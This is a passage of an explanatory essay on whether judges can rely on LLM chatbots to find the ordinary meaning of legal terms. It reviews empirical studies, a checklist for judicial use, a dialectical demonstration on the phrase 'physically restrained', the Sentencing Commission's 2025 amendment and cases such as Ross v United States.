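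The evidence most favourable to chatbots on ordinary meaning is in Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). He collected 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning and relied on one canon or dictionary argument over another. He asked 4,533 laypeople and 2,373 lawyers how they read the disputed words. Typically, about three-quarters of them agreed on a reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in roughly four disputes out of five. He gave the same material to models including GPT-4.1, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Gemini 2.5. The best model sided with the majority about as often as the judges had.

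The choice of model made little difference in Martínez's study, whereas Purushothama and colleagues found a wide spread. This is probably largely because Martínez tested commercial systems with extensive post-training. The models agreed with laypeople at much the same rate across nine temperature settings, and even at the highest they repeated their usual answer to a question more than 95% of the time. This is compatible with the variation that Lee and Egbert saw, because the replies they collected differed in how they qualified a yes, and a forced choice hides such qualifications. But Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that commercial reasoning models often changed their answers to an identical prompt when asked which party should win a whole case. Models that answer consistently about one term may not do so when a question combines many issues.

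The model's accuracy did depend on what Martínez asked for. When he polled it repeatedly for a yes or no, its answers did not accurately reflect how divided the public was. Asking what percentage of lay readers would say yes cut the error by about half, and including between two and eighteen worked examples cut it further. A judge who copied Newsom's method would therefore not be using the one that worked best.

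The models might have done well because they had read the court decisions in training. Martínez asked them to name each case, and they failed in 90 to 95% of trials. Leaving out the cases they named hardly changed the results. This check is not conclusive, because a model can learn from a decision without being able to name it. Better evidence comes from disputes over two canons that often misled the courts. Under one, a qualifier at the end of a list applies only to the last item. Under the other, a general word after a list covers only things like those listed. In many of these disputes the model agreed with ordinary readers and the judge did not, which would be surprising if the model were repeating the court's opinion.

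Purushothama and colleagues accept that Martínez's figures are broadly compatible with theirs. In the version they cite, GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the disputes, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Purushothama and colleagues say a judge should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when, while Martínez points out that courts using canons and dictionaries did no better. On accuracy alone, his comparison is fairer, because a judge who doesn't use a chatbot still has to use some other method. But a tool that is only as accurate as a judge is useful to that judge only if it is right in some of the cases the judge would get wrong, as the models sometimes were with the two canons.

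Martínez may also have tested easier disputes than the one that led Newsom to consult ChatGPT. Martínez used cases in which the judge had called the meaning plain, and chose ones that a general audience could follow, whereas Newsom turned to ChatGPT because he could not find a plain meaning for "landscaping". Martínez reports that the model's errors in predicting the level of agreement were no larger on the most ambiguous items, which is encouraging, but his sample contains few disputes that a court would openly describe as unclear.

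A model that matches the majority may still misrepresent the public. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, recruited 500 people and asked roughly half of them what amount would be legally reasonable for 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop or the notice a landlord should give before entering. They put the same questions to 26 models, 20 times each. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models reproduced the direction of laypeople's judgments about negligence, consent and contracts but often exaggerated or understated the size of the effects.

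Both works concern legal judgment rather than the meaning of words, and Patel and colleagues describe their demographic results as preliminary. A judge would find it hard to notice a similar bias in answers about meaning, because repeating the question or asking several models would tend to produce the same narrow range of answers. Newsom took the "common core" of his thirty replies as a sign that they reflected ordinary usage, but models that share a bias would also give similar answers.

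## What do the authors recommend instead, and how have courts and scholars responded?

Waldon and colleagues reject direct queries, but they do not want judges to give up chatbots. They recommend dialectical use, which they demonstrate on the phrase from *Deleon*, and they offer a checklist for any judge who uses an LLM.

### The checklist

The authors say their five-point checklist can encourage reliable results but not guarantee them. It first recommends open models, to address the worry that companies replace their chatbots and hide how they work. The authors write that a closed model cannot be "called to the stand". If a court treats a model's answer as evidence, they want the opposing party to be able to question that model further under the same conditions.

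An open model is not enough if nobody knows how the judge used it, so the authors recommend documenting the settings. The record should include the model's version, the whole exchange, the temperature, the maximum answer length and how much earlier conversation the model could take into account. The length limit matters because it favours answers that can be stated briefly. The authors also recommend starting from a blank session, which would have avoided the problem Newsom noticed after asking Claude two questions in one chat.

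Judges can guard against prejudiced prompting by using several models and prompts. They should report the reply to every rewording so that readers can see whether the answer depends on a particular wording.

The fourth recommendation is to verify specific claims, because chatbots invent facts. Newsom had suggested that invented facts matter less when a judge asks about ordinary meaning in general than when a question has one specific answer. The authors reply that a model can also invent a dictionary entry or a generalisation about usage. Chatbots that search the web may still misreport what they find, but their links make checking easier. A Brazilian judicial decision drafted with ChatGPT cited a fabricated precedent, according to Lawfare.

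Finally, the authors recommend that judges consult experts where they can, through briefs from linguists or by hiring staff who know linguistics and AI. Without such help, a judge may miss the linguistic pattern that decides the dispute, and a chatbot may not mention it.

These precautions do little to answer the objection that a chatbot's statements about a word may not reflect how people use it. A judge could try ten wordings of a question on three open models, publish every setting, and still have only metalinguistic judgments. The authors suggest also gathering data from corpora or experiments, but only if time and resources permit. If a judge skips that step, following the checklist makes the chatbot's answer easier to challenge but not much better as evidence.

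### Arguments for and against

In dialectical use, the judge asks the chatbot for arguments rather than an answer. The authors compare the chatbot to a law clerk who tests the judge's reasoning and suggests other readings. A judge cannot defend a decision on the grounds that a clerk or a chatbot said so. Because the output is not used as evidence of how people use words, Lee and Egbert's complaint about artificial meaning does not apply, and variation between answers helps by supplying more ideas. The authors would even allow closed chatbots for this purpose, provided the judge checks the chatbots' factual claims.

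For the demonstration, they returned to Ministral, the small open model from their experiment. They asked it to give the strongest argument for Newsom's theory that "physically restrained" requires tangible force, relying only on how ordinary speakers use the phrase.

Ministral's response included six reasons, one of which was an example, "The police physically restrained the protester", that most readers would take to involve contact. Another was that speakers contrast physical restraint with verbal or psychological restraint. The authors found the argument fairly cohesive, but it had obvious faults. It included claims about common usage without data, relied on legal usage although the authors had asked about ordinary English, and cited a Merriam-Webster definition of "restrain" that does not exist. The invented definition didn't support the argument either, because it covered holding someone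 back "by physical force or influence", and influence need not be tangible.

In a new chat, the authors asked Ministral for the strongest argument against the same claim. Ministral's response was that people often use the phrase more broadly, as for a child told to stay in a room as a punishment or a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms. The authors doubted that ordinary speakers would call either person physically restrained. The response also included a metaphorical use about emotions, which the authors told the model to ignore when they asked for a definition that would fit the other examples.

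The two replies contradict each other on a matter of fact. One of Ministral's replies includes the claim that the tangible-force reading has no widely accepted alternative, and the other includes the claim that ordinary speakers often use the phrase without implying force. Neither reply contains evidence of usage beyond made-up examples. A judge who saw only one could easily have taken it as a description of how people use English, which is a good reason to ask for both.

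### Two readings of "physically restrained"

In their own analysis, the authors argue that an adverb before "restrained" can describe either the means of restraint or the kind of behaviour in which someone shows restraint. A news report said that Senator Markwayne Mullin "had to be verbally restrained" by Senator Bernie Sanders from getting into a fight, meaning that Sanders used words to prevent a physical fight. A sports report called the pitcher Andy Pettitte "verbally restrained", meaning that he was careful in what he said. "Restrained" is a form of the verb in the first report and an adjective in the second.

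To show that "restrained" has separate senses, the authors use the zeugma test, which forces two senses of a word into one sentence. "Noel spent the day at a bank, and so did Liz" sounds odd if Noel was working for Wells Fargo and Liz was fishing by a river. It sounds similarly odd to say that Pettitte was restrained at a press conference and Mullin was as well at a Senate hearing, if somebody had to hold Mullin back. Merriam-Webster's real entries also separate the adjective from the verb.

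On this analysis, "physically restrained" can mean restrained by physical means, or showing restraint in one's physical movements. The authors think the phrase plainly has the first meaning in the Sentencing Guidelines. The same provision imposes a larger increase if the robber "abducted" anyone, which also describes something one person does to another. The Guidelines define the phrase as "forcible restraint of the victim such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". And if the phrase covered anyone who limited their movements in a way that helped the robber, it would apply to far too many cases.

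The authors agree with Newsom that pointing a gun is not enough, but for a different reason. Newsom thought the ordinary meaning of the phrase required tangible force, while the authors think the phrase is ambiguous by itself and the context supplies that requirement.

The cashier in *Deleon* fits neither reading neatly. The robber imposed the restraint, so the cashier was not simply showing self-control, as Pettitte was. A court that applies the increase when a robber holds someone at gunpoint can therefore treat "restrained" as a verb, as the authors do, and still say that "physically" describes the effect on the victim's movement. The comparison with "abducted" does not rule out this reading, because a robber can abduct someone at gunpoint without touching them. The definition is better evidence against it, although the Eleventh Circuit had read "such as" to mean that tying, binding and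 locking up were only examples. The authors' strongest argument is that the increase is supposed to single out worse robberies, and a threat that stops the victim from moving is part of almost every armed robbery.

The authors say their demonstration "led to the discovery of an ambiguity", but the chatbot, Ministral, never distinguished the two readings. Trained linguists recognised them in its examples, then established them with published sentences, a grammatical test and a real dictionary. The demonstration does not show that a judge without that training would have noticed the ambiguity, or that a judge would reason better with the chatbot.

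### Does dialectical use escape prejudiced prompting?

Requiring a judge to ask for both sides avoids part of the problem, because the judge cannot then present one reply as the neutral verdict of a machine. If the judge adopts an argument, it appears in the opinion as the judge's own reasoning, and the losing party can challenge it without knowing the seed or the system prompt.

But the judge still writes the questions and decides which argument wins. In the demonstration, the authors chose which claim to test, ran each prompt once and told the model which of its examples to drop. They had a sensible reason for dropping the metaphor, but a judge could use the same freedom to steer the argument. The authors also found the examples for one side convincing and those for the other doubtful. A judge might conclude from this that the second position is weak, when Ministral had only defended it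 poorly. A judge who has already decided can also use a chatbot to find respectable reasons for the decision.

The authors say that a judge who verifies the factual claims need not worry much about how the model was made. That holds for the arguments the model gives, but checking them will not reveal an argument it left out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that a model may omit reasonable interpretations, which leaves the user with fewer to consider. Asking several models would help, but the authors call this useful and "not strictly necessary" for dialectical use. The opposing lawyers are a better safeguard because they have an incentive to supply the missing argument, provided the judge raises the point before deciding.

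### "No vehicles in the park"

The authors draw a more general lesson for textualists from their disagreement with Newsom over "physically restrained". They object to working out a term's meaning in isolation and then applying that meaning to the law. This can work for a phrase like "thirty five Years" in the Constitution's age requirement for presidents, which means much the same everywhere. It fails for many other words, as they illustrate with variants of a rule well known to lawyers, "No vehicles may enter the park".

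A rule that bans "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" arguably covers motorcycles but not roller skates. A rule that bans "cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles" would cover roller skates too. A rule that bans vehicles from Retiro Park in Madrid, which has a large lake, plausibly covers canoes. A survey asking people whether a canoe is a vehicle would not settle the last case, even if nearly everyone said no. The authors are therefore also sceptical of surveys about a word in the abstract, and of relying heavily on a dictionary definition as if it held in every context.

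The park examples show that general definitions are unreliable, which weakens Newsom's fallback position that judges should ask chatbots only for such definitions. But the examples do not count against every direct query. A judge could paste the whole rule into the prompt, including the part about the lake, and ask how an ordinary reader would understand "vehicles" there. The authors have to rely on their other objections to argue against that kind of query.

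### The Sentencing Commission changes the rule

The authors also took their analysis to the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines. The Commission was already considering the phrase because the federal appeals courts disagreed about it. Its notice of 2 January 2025, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, listed five circuits that applied the increase to a victim held at gunpoint and six that largely required something physical.

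The notice set out three options. The first would have applied the increase with or without physical measures. The second would have limited it to victims whose movement was "restricted through physical contact or confinement". The third would have kept the two-level increase for those victims and added a one-level increase for people restrained by other means, such as a gun. The Department of Justice (2025) urged the Commission not to make physical contact an absolute requirement.

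On 15 February the five authors sent a letter with Jonathan Wroblewski of Harvard Law School, a former member of the Commission who had read their draft and suggested submitting it. They explained the two readings and argued that the broader one would apply the increase to nearly every robbery. The letter appears in the Commission's *Reply Public Comment on Certain Proposed Amendments* (2025) and is one of 20 replies in the sample on the Commission's page *Public Comment 2025 Proposed Amendments*.

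The Commission chose physical contact or confinement. The article, which went to press before the change took effect, describes the April text as a proposed revision consistent with its analysis. By then, according to its *Federal Register Notice* (2025), the Commission had adopted the amendments and submitted them to Congress on 30 April, to take effect on 1 November 2025. A Commission podcast page from later in November, *Episode 36* (2025), treats them as in force.

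Nothing in the public record shows that the letter caused this. The wording the Commission adopted is almost identical to an option it had published six weeks before the letter. The letter could have influenced which option the Commission chose, but in its official reasons, *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2025), the Commission mentions neither the letter nor the linguistic argument. It cites the split between the circuits and uneven sentencing, since pointing a gun at a victim had led to total increases of five to eight levels.

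The Commission removed the phrase "physically restrained" from the robbery guideline and two extortion guidelines without deciding what it had meant. It also rewrote the separate increase for firearms, so that pointing a gun at a particular victim now adds six levels. Another guideline, on restraint of victims in general, still uses the phrase, and the Commission warned against drawing any inference about its scope, so the authors' analysis could still matter there.

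### Responses from judges and scholars

The article has drawn few published responses so far. The authors thank Newsom, among others, for "helpful comments", which shows that he engaged with a draft but not that he agreed with it. Wroblewski wrote about the linguistic analysis in his newsletter in May 2025, but as a co-signer of the letter he is hardly independent. Purushothama and colleagues continue the article's argument with larger tests of chatbots, and two of the article's authors took part in that work.

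Much more has been written on the wider question of whether judges should use LLMs to interpret law. The closest parallel is *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), in which Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude that LLMs "are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Grimmelmann summarized a draft on his blog, The Laboratorium, in July 2025, writing that any empirical method of interpretation has to bridge two gaps. The reliability gap concerns whether the method gives consistent and reproducible results, and he describes the results reported by LLM proponents as brittle and often arbitrary. The epistemic gap concerns whether the method measures what it claims to measure. He argues that neither the size of the training data nor the persuasiveness of the output can show that it does.

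Both objections resemble those of Waldon and colleagues. But Grimmelmann and colleagues also address proposals to let LLMs decide whole cases and write the opinions. They add an argument about legitimacy, that a computer can produce words but something more is needed to make those words an act of legal interpretation. Under dialectical use, the judge would have to supply what is missing.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They distinguish ambiguity, where a term has separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. The distinction shows a limit of Waldon and co-authors' demonstration. They analyze "physically restrained" as ambiguous, so a linguist can identify the readings and look for context that selects one. But "landscaping" is mainly vague, so the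 zeugma test gives little help in deciding whether the word covers a trampoline, and Waldon and co-authors did not try a full dialectical exchange on it.

Arbel and Hoffman argued for LLM interpretation before the article appeared, so their work is not a response to it. Better support for their side comes from Martínez's finding that the best model agreed with lay readers about as often as judges did. That finding concerns direct queries and leaves open whether asking models for arguments would work better or worse.

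Practising lawyers are still discussing Newsom's proposal. In August 2026, the bar journal Colorado Lawyer published an article on *Snell* telling readers that LLM-generated definitions may influence how courts interpret insurance policies and other contracts.

Judges have also used chatbots for questions other than the meaning of words. The D.C. Court of Appeals decided one such case, *Ross v United States*, in February 2025, months before the article was published. The trial court had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary, the appeals court reversed because the government had not proved how hot the car became or that the dog showed signs of distress. Judge Shanker wrote for the majority that the government must prove its case with evidence, not appeals to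 common knowledge.

Judge Deahl cited ChatGPT in his dissent. According to the National Law Review, he asked whether it could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such conditions created a plain and strong likelihood of harming the dog, and it answered yes. On the facts of an earlier case, it answered that a car was probably worth more than $1,000, but that it would need more information to say so beyond a reasonable doubt. In a concurrence, Judge Howard connected the use of ChatGPT in the case with Newsom's opinions and was optimistic about courts adopting such tools if they deal with security and privacy.

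Deahl's question was about heat and dogs rather than how people use a word, so the article's main objection does not apply to it, though the worries about wording and verification do. His prompt asked the model both to report what commonly happens in a hot car and to apply the criminal standard of proof, and the model answered both with a single confident yes. An expert witness could have testified about the heat, and the defence could have cross-examined that witness.
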